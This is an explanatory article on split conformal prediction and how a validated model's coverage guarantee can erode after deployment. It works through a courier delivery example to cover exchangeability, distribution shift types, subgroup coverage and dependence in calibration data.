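# How a validated model can lose its coverage after promotion without any error signal

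## What the certificate says at promotion

A predictive model uses what an organisation knows about a case to estimate something still unknown, such as how long a delivery will take, whether a borrower will repay, or what a scan shows. Before acting on these estimates, the organisation normally tests the model on held-out data, which are past cases with known outcomes that played no part in building the model. Promotion is the decision to move the model from testing into live use. The certificate is the statistical statement that the model had to satisfy on the held-out data to be promoted.

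The certificate discussed here concerns a model's uncertainty rather than, for instance, its average error. Besides a single best guess, a model can return a prediction set, which is an interval of values or a list of possible outcomes meant to include the true one. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome, and a miss is a case in which it does not. A typical certificate puts coverage at 90% or more. After promotion, coverage can fall well below that figure while the software keeps working normally, with every request answered in the right format and no faults logged. To explain how this happens, we first need to state exactly what the test established, which is narrower than the 90% figure suggests.

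A courier firm, for example, might use a model to predict delivery times. The features, X, are what the firm knows when an order comes in, such as the distance, the hour, the weather and the number of couriers on shift. The outcome, Y, is the number of minutes until the parcel arrives. The joint law is the probability distribution of X and Y together. It describes which orders come in and how long each kind takes. At validation, the model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes for every kind of delivery. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so an interval extending about 16.4 minutes either side of the prediction has 90% coverage. If the model predicts 40 minutes, the firm can tell the customer to expect the parcel in 24 to 56 minutes.

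The firm does not know any of this beforehand. It has a trained model and a log of past deliveries, and it needs a way to calculate the 16.4 minutes from the log without assuming that errors are normally distributed.

### How split conformal prediction sets the interval

Split conformal prediction is such a method. It builds prediction sets from a fixed model and one number taken from held-out cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the procedure for any model and any kind of outcome. The procedure has four steps.

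1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data, then leave it alone.
2. Take n other labelled cases, the calibration data, and compute a score for each. A score is a number saying how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction (the literature often calls it a nonconformity score). The courier firm uses the absolute error in minutes.
3. Sort the n scores in increasing order and pick the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the tolerated miss rate, 0.10 for a 90% target, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This k-th score is the threshold.
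4. For a new case, include in the prediction set every outcome whose score would be no larger than the threshold. With absolute error as the score, the result is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

With 999 calibration deliveries, k is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The firm sorts its absolute errors and takes the 900th, which is close to 16.4 minutes.

The guarantee depends on the n + 1 in step 3, which accounts for the new case's own score, unknown until its outcome is known. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, write the same rule as a quantile of the n calibration scores together with one extra score set to infinity, the worst value the missing score could take. The correction has a large effect in small samples. With eight calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid interval is the whole number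 line. A finite interval at this target needs at least nine cases, and with exactly nine the threshold is the largest of their errors.

Absolute error gives every delivery an interval of the same width. Other scores change the shape of the prediction set without changing steps 3 and 4. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local spread gives wider intervals to the kinds of delivery whose times vary more. A score built on estimated quantiles lets an interval extend further on the late side than the early side, which would suit couriers, who are seldom very early. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the score can be minus the estimated probability of a class, and the prediction set then contains every class whose probability is high enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score can produce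 sets too large to be useful.

### Exchangeability and the proof

The claim that this procedure reaches 90% coverage depends on exchangeability. The cases Z₁, …, Zₙ, each a pair of features and outcome, are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Suppose an urn holds six red balls and four blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. The probability of red then blue is 6/10 × 4/9 = 24/90, and the probability of blue then red is 4/10 × 6/9, which is also 24/90. Order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable, and each draw taken by itself has the same 6/10 chance of being red. But the draws are not independent, because the second ball has a 5/9 chance of being red after a red ball and a 6/9 chance after a blue one. The courier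 firm's calibration deliveries are likewise exchangeable but not independent when an analyst picks them at random from a finite log and never picks the same delivery twice.

Dependence can also come from a shared cause. Suppose nobody knows whether roadworks are slowing the whole city throughout the period that produces both the calibration deliveries and the new one. Any two delivery times are then correlated, since one slow delivery makes it more likely that there are roadworks. The sequence is still exchangeable because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when the order carries information. If deliveries slow down a little every week, the last case tends to have the longest time, so a shuffle would change the distribution.

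To prove the coverage guarantee, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, q the threshold, and Sₙ₊₁ the new delivery's eventual score. By step 4, the interval contains the true delivery time exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so coverage is the probability that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

The proof requires the model to be fixed without using the calibration data. Every score, old or new, then comes from applying the same function to one case, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable whenever the n + 1 cases are. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests*, a documentation page for an open-source library of conformal methods, relies on the same fact, that a function trained on one split of an exchangeable dataset leaves the remaining cases exchangeable. Suppose instead that the model has memorised the calibration deliveries. All their errors are zero, so the threshold is zero, and the interval for a new delivery is a single point, which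 will almost never equal the true value. Ordinary overfitting to the calibration data also makes the intervals too narrow, though less severely, and choosing among several candidate models by their results on that data can do the same.

The next premise is that the n calibration deliveries and the new delivery are exchangeable. We also assume for now that no two of their scores are equal. Every ordering of the n + 1 scores is then equally likely, so the new score's rank, counted from the smallest, is uniform on 1, 2, …, n + 1.

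What remains is counting. If Sₙ₊₁ is below the threshold, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most k. If it is above the threshold, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k + 1. The interval therefore contains the true time exactly when the rank is k or less, and

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With n = 999, this probability is 900/1,000, or exactly 90%. With n = 100, it is 91/101, or about 90.1%, because of the rounding in step 3. In general, the rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1), and ties between scores can only raise the probability.

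This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or a good model. A bad model also gets 90% coverage, but with wider intervals. For example, if delivery times have a standard deviation of 25 minutes, a model that predicts the average for every order reaches 90% with intervals of roughly 41 minutes to either side (assuming, for this example only, that the times are normally distributed). A team that cares about usefulness will therefore want a limit on the width of the intervals as well as a certificate of coverage.

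Cases set aside for calibration cannot help to train the model. A variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model with the new case included, once for each outcome that case might have. Barber and colleagues note that it often yields more precise intervals but takes much more computation. The split version is the natural choice for a model that has to answer a stream of orders from one set of trained parameters.

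### Average, deployed and subgroup coverage

The probability in the proof is an average over which deliveries end up in the calibration data and which delivery comes next. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. It describes what would happen if the firm repeated the exercise many times, each time with new calibration data and one new delivery.

A firm usually calibrates once and applies the resulting threshold to every order until somebody recalibrates. If the 999 calibration deliveries happened to include too many easy ones, the threshold will be too small for that whole period. The coverage of the threshold in use, called deployed coverage here, is therefore a random quantity that is fixed at calibration. It may be 89% or 91%, and the firm cannot tell which from the proof.

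Its distribution has a simple form if the cases are independent draws from one law and the scores are continuous. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores, so that F(s) is the probability that a score is at most s. Deployed coverage is then F(q). Applying F to a continuous score turns it into a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and it preserves the order, so F(q) is simply the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. For that number to fall at a point u, one of the n must lie at u, k − 1 must lie below and n − k above. Counting the ways to assign these roles gives the density

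n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × uᵏ⁻¹ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the proof above. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2), where m is the mean, so its spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases.

For a 90% target, the formula gives these values. The last column applies them to the delivery example, where the ideal threshold is 16.4 minutes.

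| Calibration cases (n) | k | Deployed coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of coverage | Corresponding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 83% to 95% | 13.9 to 19.7 min |
| 999 | 900 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.95 points | 88.1% to 91.8% | 15.6 to 17.4 min |
| 9,999 | 9,000 | Beta(9000, 1000) | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% | 16.2 to 16.7 min |

With 99 calibration cases, a firm that did everything right can easily end up with intervals that miss 15% of the time. Even with 999 cases, the deployed coverage is below 90% in just under half of all calibrations. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the average over all calibrations. But this matters when someone later compares a live miss rate with the target, because all live cases share one threshold. If deployed coverage is 88.5%, the long-run miss rate is 11.5% from the first day, even if nothing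 in the world has changed, and more live cases will only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

A firm that wants better odds can use a higher score than the 900th of its 999, chosen so that the Beta distribution puts 95% of its weight above 90%. That requires roughly the 915th score and widens the interval in the example from 16.4 to about 17.2 minutes on each side. The firm can then certify, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration data, that the threshold in use covers at least 90% of cases.

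Suppose the firm also sets aside another 1,000 labelled deliveries and counts how many fall inside their intervals. This test estimates deployed coverage, but its sampling error adds another 0.95 points to the variation from calibration. Combining the two errors, the test result varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a result of 88.5% is unremarkable. A promotion rule that required at least 90% would reject nearly half of all correctly calibrated models. A sensible rule therefore allows some tolerance, which the certificate should state.

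Neither marginal nor deployed coverage determines how often the prediction set contains the true outcome for a particular kind of case. Subgroup coverage is that probability for cases in a stated group, and an overall 90% can hide large differences between groups. In a variant of the delivery example, four fifths of the orders are urban, with an error standard deviation of 8.4 minutes, and one fifth are rural, with 15.9 minutes. The same threshold of 16.4 minutes then covers about 95% of urban deliveries and 70% of rural ones, which gives 90% overall (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). The certificate is still correct, although about three in ten rural customers get an interval that misses the true delivery time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, raise a closely related concern about clinical models, where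 average performance can hide deterioration among particular groups of patients.

The direct remedy, for groups the firm can name beforehand, is to calibrate each group separately and give it its own threshold. Cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument still applies. But each group has a smaller calibration set, which makes its deployed coverage more variable. For a rural group with 199 calibration cases, the standard deviation of deployed coverage is 2.1 percentage points, more than twice that of the pooled data. Scaling scores by an estimated local spread also helps, but only as far as the estimate is right, and the guarantee is still an average over all cases. The subgroup figures also matter after promotion, because overall coverage falls if the share of rural orders rises, even when neither group has changed.

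### What the certificate leaves open

Under the courier firm's certificate, the interval for one further delivery from the same distribution as the calibration deliveries contains the true time with probability at least 90%, averaged over calibration samples and over all kinds of delivery. The most important condition is that the further delivery comes from the same distribution. The theorem assumes this, and the test does not establish it. The certificate has no expiry date because its guarantee does not involve time, and it includes no forecast that the distribution will stay the same until next month.

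The usual way of making held-out data tends to hide this. Suppose the log covers twelve months and deliveries became slower in the autumn. The analyst shuffles the log, trains the model on half of it, and calibrates and tests on the rest. Shuffling spreads the autumn deliveries evenly over all the parts, so the calibration and test cases are exchangeable whatever happened during the year. Test coverage therefore comes out near 90% however much the log drifted. The next live delivery was not part of the shuffle, and the analyst's procedure cannot ensure that it resembles a random draw from last year's log. That depends on the city and its traffic.

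A more demanding design holds back the most recent weeks of data and tests the model on them. Banks call this out-of-time testing, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it alongside out-of-sample testing among the ways to evaluate a model during development. It provides better evidence because it measures how coverage changed over one real period. But that period is already over, and a model that kept its coverage through a quiet October may still lose it in December.

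Barber and colleagues state that deployment in practice often violates exchangeability, through drift over time, correlation between cases and other causes. They call the resulting shortfall, the target coverage minus the actual coverage, the coverage gap. Averaged over calibration samples, the gap at promotion is zero or slightly negative. Afterwards it depends on how far and in what direction the joint law has moved, and the certificate puts no limit on it. The running system does not check for this gap. It repeats only the last of the four steps, which needs the new features, the stored model and the stored threshold, and the computation works equally well whether or not the new case resembles the old ones.

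Official rules and guidance also cover monitoring after approval. For United States banks, the Federal Reserve guidance of April 2026 counts ongoing monitoring and the comparison of model outputs with real outcomes among sound practices. The guidance is not binding, excludes generative and agentic AI, and lets the frequency and scope of monitoring vary with the model, the available data and the stakes. In the European Union, Article 83 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) legally requires manufacturers of medical devices to maintain and update a post-market surveillance system for each device. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires adverse event reporting for all devices, but its scheme evaluates a device at one point in time and presumes that the device will stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research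 Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A model can lose its coverage even if none of its parameters have changed since approval. Plans to look for such a loss appear to be uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

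## How the joint law of features and outcomes can move

The certificate applies to the joint law that produced the calibration data. When that law moves, the effect on coverage depends on which part of it has moved. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out two equivalent ways to split it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y).

In the first version, P(X) describes which orders come in, and P(Y given X) describes how long an order with given features takes. In the second, P(Y) describes how common each delivery time is, and P(X given Y) describes what orders with a given delivery time look like. The second version is odd for deliveries, since distance affects the time and not the reverse, but it suits problems in which the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms.

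Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same, for example when a model trained on younger patients is used on an older population. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same, for example when disease rates differ between hospitals but the symptoms don't. Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), for example when a revised treatment protocol changes what happens to patients with the same features. These examples come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026). Strict definitions of concept shift, including the one in that paper, also require P(X) to stay constant, but the looser definition used here is more convenient for a live system, where P(X) and P(Y given X) usually both change.

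Any of these changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A bridge closes overnight, a delivery area grows by a few streets a month, and the December rush comes back every year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, expect live data to drift slowly more often than to jump once and settle.

### Covariate shift and the trip mix

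Suppose, as with the urban and rural orders above, that the courier firm's threshold covers 95% of short trips and 70% of long ones, and that 80% of trips at validation are short. Overall coverage at validation is then 90%.

After promotion, the firm wins a contract with a furniture shop on the edge of the city, and long trips rise from 20% to 60% of orders. Long trips take the same time as before, and the law of Y given X has not changed. The model still covers 95% of short trips and 70% of long ones, but total coverage falls from 90% to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, which doubles the miss rate.

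The loss comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of trip. If the threshold covered 90% of each, the mix would not matter. With a difference of 25 points, every percentage point of orders that moves from short to long lowers coverage by a quarter of a point. If the long-trip share grew by one point a week, coverage would take 40 weeks to fall from 90% to 80%, barely changing from one week to the next. If the whole shift happened in December and reversed in January, coverage would be 80% for December but about 89.2% for the year (assuming equal deliveries each month), so an annual review could easily miss the drop.

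The mix can also become easier, and coverage rises to 92.5% when 90% of trips are short. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same pattern with four groups whose proportions differ between calibration and use. With a single threshold, coverage stays roughly on target under one new mix, falls well below it under another, and rises well above it under a third.

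### Concept shift on the same trips

If the mix returns to 80/20 but a new parking rule makes couriers walk the last stretch in the city centre, every short trip takes about 10.7 minutes longer. The model still predicts the old times, so its errors on short trips centre on about 10.7 minutes instead of zero, and the interval covers only 75% of those trips. Total coverage is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 70% = 74%.

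The firm receives the same kinds of order as before, so P(X) has not changed. Coverage of short trips would also fall to 75% without any average delay if the standard deviation of short-trip errors rose from 8.4 to about 14.3 minutes.

### Label shift and the class mix

Label shift is easiest to see when the outcome is a class. Suppose the firm has a second model that uses a photograph of each parcel to return a prediction set drawn from two classes, "intact" and "damaged", which describe the parcel's contents. The set contains the true class for 92% of intact parcels and 60% of damaged ones. With 15 intact parcels for every damaged one, total coverage is (15 × 92% + 60%) / 16 = 90%.

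A sorting machine then malfunctions at one depot, and half the parcels there arrive damaged. If photographs of damaged and intact parcels each look as they did before, P(X given Y) has not changed, and the two class coverages are still 92% and 60%. But because the two classes are equally common at this depot, total coverage there is the simple average, 76%.

Label shift normally changes P(Y given X) too. Suppose a dent is visible in the photographs of 10% of intact parcels and 50% of damaged ones. If intact parcels outnumber damaged ones 15 to 1, a parcel with a dent has a 25% chance of being damaged, because there are three intact parcels with dents for every damaged one. At 1 to 1, the chance is 83%. This is why Dolin and colleagues can list a change in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift, their term for concept shift. Covariate shift also normally changes P(Y). For example,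 more long trips raise the average delivery time. Each name identifies the factor that stays constant, and the other factors often change together.

### Why the scores decide coverage

Live coverage is F(q), where F is the distribution function of the live scores and q is still the threshold from calibration. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same expression. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) conclude that any type of shift affects coverage through the distribution of the scores. The features may have hundreds of dimensions, but the score is a single number, and many changes in the raw data leave its distribution unchanged.

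For example, suppose the share of customers who order through the firm's app rises from 10% to 90%. The model does not use the ordering channel, and its errors have the same distribution for both channels. Comparing old and new order records would reveal a large shift, but coverage would remain 90%.

A shift in a feature can lower coverage even if the model ignores that feature, because the model's errors may still depend on it. They depend on the channel, for example, if app customers type vaguer addresses and couriers spend longer looking for the door. Butler and colleagues describe a related case, confounder shift, in which an unobserved variable influences both the features and the outcome. A change in the distribution of that variable can alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y given X) at once, even if every causal mechanism stays the same.

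A concept shift can also leave coverage unchanged. Suppose couriers in one district used to arrive five minutes later than predicted on average, and a new route makes them five minutes early on average, with the same spread. The law of Y given X has changed, but the distribution of absolute errors has not.

Even a change in the law of the scores affects coverage only if it changes the share of scores below the threshold. If the missed deliveries went from half an hour late to three hours late, coverage would still be 90%, so a firm that cares about the size of its errors has to measure it separately. Coverage above target also has a drawback, which is why *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) defines the coverage gap as an absolute difference, which includes any excess. In the 90/10 trip mix, customers get intervals wider than a 90% target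 requires, though fewer of them get an interval that misses.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A shift is any change in the joint law. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if the model's live risk, meaning its expected loss, exceeds its risk at validation by more than a stated tolerance. If the loss is 1 for each error or miss and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate or miss rate.

Suppose the courier firm tolerates two extra percentage points, so a miss rate above 12% counts as harmful. The furniture contract (20% missed) and the parking rule (26%) are then harmful shifts, while the 90/10 mix (7.5%) and the harmless version of the move to the app (10%) are not. The 90/10 mix is a covariate shift that lowered the miss rate, and the move to the app changed the order records greatly without raising it, so neither the type of a shift nor its size determines whether it is harmful. Podkopaev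 and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on harm rather than on whether the shift is a covariate or a label shift, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and raise the cost of running a model.

One of their examples shows how a large label shift can leave a model's error rate unchanged. Points in a plane belong to two classes, each normally distributed with unit variance, whose centres lie two units from a dividing line, on opposite sides. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A model that separates the classes along the line gets about 2.3% of each class wrong, so its overall error rate is about 2.3% at any mix. The parcel classifier, by contrast, lost coverage under label shift because its coverage differed so much between its two classes.

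Covariate shift can likewise be harmless or harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults is harmless, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is lower and varies less, but a shift towards patients much older than those in the training data is harmful.

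There is some evidence from real data that a shift can leave a model's performance intact. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports benign shifts in income and hospital readmission data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examines a tumour classifier at its deployment site and two outside sites, and concludes that a large change in the input images may leave the classification boundary unaffected. In that study, input shift was a useful sign that something had changed, but it did not reliably predict degradation on its own.

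### Losses that the total hides

A shift can lower coverage for one group while leaving total coverage unchanged. Suppose the courier firm hands its short trips to a bicycle fleet with a very regular schedule and takes vans away from the long trips. The standard deviation of the errors falls to 4 minutes on short trips and rises to about 24 minutes on long ones. The same threshold now covers practically 100% of short trips and 50% of long ones. At the original 80/20 mix, total coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, the certified level.

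Per 1,000 deliveries, the firm's intervals used to miss the true delivery time on 40 short trips and 60 long ones. They now miss on 100 long trips and hardly any short ones. The total number of misses hasn't changed, so no test of total coverage could detect a fault, however many deliveries it used. But half of the customers who receive long-trip deliveries now get an interval that misses the true time.

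In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that predicts unplanned readmission with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may not be clinically significant, but the decline within some subgroup could be large enough to be harmful. Their method tests whether performance has declined by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. A domain expert chooses the tolerance and the minimum size in advance. Whether a shift counts as harmful therefore depends on the tolerance and on which group's miss rate the firm decides to measure.

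### Can the types be told apart?

The remedy for a loss of coverage depends on the type of shift. Reweighting the calibration data can help with covariate or label shift, for instance, while concept shift usually calls for newly labelled cases. But according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), almost all real-world shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift, and Butler and colleagues consider joint shifts more common than not in healthcare. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of flu season, when the disease becomes more common and mutations or partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms. If the symptoms do change, neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds.

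Some mixtures are factorizable joint shifts, meaning that the ratio of the new joint density to the old one is a function of X times a function of Y. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) shows that any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form, and that any shift of this form is equivalent to one label shift and one covariate shift in succession. The parking rule does not have this form because it changes delivery times for short trips but not for long ones, and no single function of Y can describe both.

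Before outcomes arrive, even pure label shift and pure covariate shift can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose dents appear in 30% of live parcel photographs, up from 12.5% at validation. Under label shift, dents still appear in 10% of undamaged parcels and 50% of damaged ones, so half the parcels must be damaged (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%). Under covariate shift, the chance of damage stays at 25% for parcels with a dent and about 3.6% for the rest, so only 10% of parcels are damaged. Both assumptions fit the observed 30%, and Tasche (2023) points out in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that no amount of data can separate them when only the old cases have labels. Choosing between them requires finding out what happened at the depot.

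The type of shift also depends on what the firm records. The furniture contract caused a covariate shift because distance was one of the features. If the firm had never recorded distance, the same orders would have had familiar features but slower, less predictable deliveries, which is concept shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) suggests that missing variables like this are the reason concept shifts are prevalent in tabular data.

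Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the features. If a mapping supplier switched from miles to kilometres, recorded distances would rise by about 60%, and orders would appear to have moved towards long trips even though the trips themselves had not changed. The firm would need to convert the units rather than reweight towards long trips. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved estimates of current performance and of the gain from repairing the faults.

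Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can try to divide a loss between P(X) and P(Y given X), but the division is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the furniture contract and the parking rule take effect together. Total coverage is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 70% = 72%, a loss of 18 points. The formula that Singh and colleagues use applies the change in mix first, which lowers coverage from 90% to 80%, and then the change in delivery times, which lowers it to 72%. In the opposite order, the parking rule lowers coverage from 90% to 74%, and the mix accounts for only the last two points. The results differ because the parking rule lowers coverage only for short trips, which make up a smaller share of trips after the contract.

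*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a compromise that compares the old and new laws of Y given X on a shared distribution of features, which gives most weight to cases common in both periods. If p and q are the old and new densities of X, the shared density is proportional to pq / (p + q). For the courier firm, this gives 64% short trips and 36% long ones. On that mix, the parking rule lowers coverage from 86% to 73.2%, and the change in trips accounts for the remaining 5.2 points of the loss.

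| How the analyst divides the 18 points | Trip mix | Parking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 10 | 8 |
| Change the delivery times first | 2 | 16 |
| Compare on the shared distribution | 5.2 | 12.8 |

In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia has 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The drop could mean that Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already found difficult to predict, or that people with the same recorded features have different chances of employment in the two states. Cai and colleagues can compare those chances only for kinds of people found in both states. Similarly, if the courier firm starts delivering to an island by ferry, it has no earlier ferry trips to compare the new delivery times with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) extends the comparison to such cases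 by using optimal transport to pair old feature values with new ones at the smallest total distance, and then comparing the outcome distributions within each pair. The result therefore depends on how the analyst measures the distance between the features of a van trip and those of a ferry trip.

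## How dependence, selection and the model's own effects break exchangeability

Every shift in the previous section had an outside cause, such as a new contract, a parking rule or a faulty machine, but exchangeability can also fail without one. The calibration cases may share information that the next case lacks, the team may have used them to choose the model, or the model may influence the cases it predicts.

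### Cases that share a depot or a day

Suppose the courier firm has many depots, and the model's average error differs between them because of lifts, loading bays and other local conditions missing from the model's inputs. These averages have a standard deviation of 6 minutes across depots, and the errors on single deliveries vary around their depot's average with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. Over all depots, the errors still have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, since 6² + 8² = 10².

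The firm takes all its calibration and test deliveries from one depot, whose average error happens to be zero. The threshold is about 13.2 minutes instead of 16.4, and test coverage is close to 90%. When the firm then uses the model at its other depots, coverage averages about 81%, even though no depot has changed. At a depot where deliveries take 12 minutes longer than predicted on average, it is about 56%. More calibration deliveries from the first depot would not help, because they would all share that depot's average error.

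In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study grouped data, such as a sample of classrooms in a city with several children from each. Children in the same classroom tend to resemble each other, so the children in the study are not exchangeable with a child from a new classroom. The data have a weaker property, hierarchical exchangeability, which means that reordering whole groups, or the cases within a group, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Under this weaker property, ordinary split conformal prediction has no coverage guarantee for a new group.

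Lee and colleagues' method gives every calibration group the same total weight, regardless of its size, and gives that same weight to an infinite score that represents the new group. With K calibration groups, each weight is 1/(K + 1). A finite interval at a 90% target therefore needs at least nine depots, however many deliveries each depot has, just as ordinary split conformal prediction needs at least nine cases.

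A new delivery from a depot already in the calibration data is an easier case. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, accepts a split that mixes sites when the model will serve the same mixture of established sites. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, in which the firm has seen a few outcomes from the new group. The right split therefore depends on where the firm plans to use the model.

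Deliveries on the same day can also share weather and traffic. Suppose the threshold covers 95% of deliveries on ordinary days and 70% on bad days, when there is heavy rain or an accident on the ring road. Each day of the year has a one in five chance of being bad, independently of the other days, so coverage is 90% on average. The firm calibrates on 1,000 deliveries from 20 days and then records the outcomes of another 1,000 over the next 20 days.

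Each day's 50 deliveries share the same conditions, so the coverage observed in the second period varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with about 1.3 points if all deliveries were independent. A result of 85% is therefore only about 1.5 standard deviations below the target. Under independence it would be almost four, and the firm would have good reason to think something had broken. A month with eight bad days instead of four is enough to produce 85% coverage (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%).

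Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, use the same figures, 85% observed against a 90% target, for intervals that predict electricity demand. They ask whether persistent forecast errors could explain the shortfall. For n calibration cases, m later cases and dependence that fades quickly enough, they show that the standard deviation of observed coverage is approximately

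σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

Here σ² is the variance of a single hit or miss plus all the covariances between hits and misses at different times. For independent cases at a 90% target it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and in the example with bad days it is about 0.58. Zhai and colleagues estimate it by splitting the calibration data into blocks of consecutive cases and measuring how much coverage varies between blocks. Some series have such long memory that the covariances do not add up to a finite number. The spread of observed coverage then shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, and in the most persistent series observed coverage no longer follows a normal distribution.

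Average coverage falls much less than these swings suggest. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulate errors that each depend on a new random shock and the last t shocks. The loss of average coverage appears to be proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration cases. They prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of series whose distribution is stable over time and whose dependence fades. An earlier bound was of order √(t/n). Ignoring constants, with t = 10 and n = 1,000, the new bound is 1% and the earlier one is 10%. The loss is small because the next case is strongly related to only the last few calibration cases, and a few scores can hardly move a quantile of 1,000. Short-range dependence leaves the 90% figure nearly correct as a long-run average but makes it a much poorer guide to coverage in any single month.

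### Why a shuffled test passes

As explained in the first section, a test on shuffled data gives coverage near 90% whatever happened while the firm collected the log. Shuffling divides each day's deliveries between the calibration and test data, so almost every day in the test data also appears in the calibration data. Next month, however, every delivery will come from a day that is not in the calibration data.

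Barber and colleagues tested full conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, covering about two and a half years. They set a 90% coverage target and refitted a simple linear model at every step using all earlier records. Coverage was 85.2% with the records in their original order and 89.9% after a random shuffle. Transfers were noisier in the middle of the period, and coverage stayed low for much of that time. The shuffle spread the noisy records evenly, so their effect on coverage no longer showed in the result.

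Mean coverage can stay high while coverage for many individual agents drops. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) uses the European weather data set E-OBS to report coverage separately for each agent, meaning each party that shares costs under its method. Under random splits, mean coverage stayed at about 96% and at most 5.1% of agents fell below 90%. Under time-ordered splits, as the calibration set grew from 10 to 50 cases, mean coverage fell only from 95.7% to 93.1%, but the share of agents below 90% rose from 12.9% to 25.2%. Under exchangeability, a larger calibration set should make coverage steadier, so the paper attributes the decline to change over time.

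Other performance measures show the same difference between splits. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts when programmers will remove lines of code, and scores a model by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the split kept each file whole, about 0.75 when it kept together all lines added in one commit (a single recorded change to the code), and 0.72 when the evaluation ran forward in time. Lines from one commit tend to have similar outcomes, and a split by file can put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem with computing jobs, where a random split puts the same users, groups and applications in both the training and test data.

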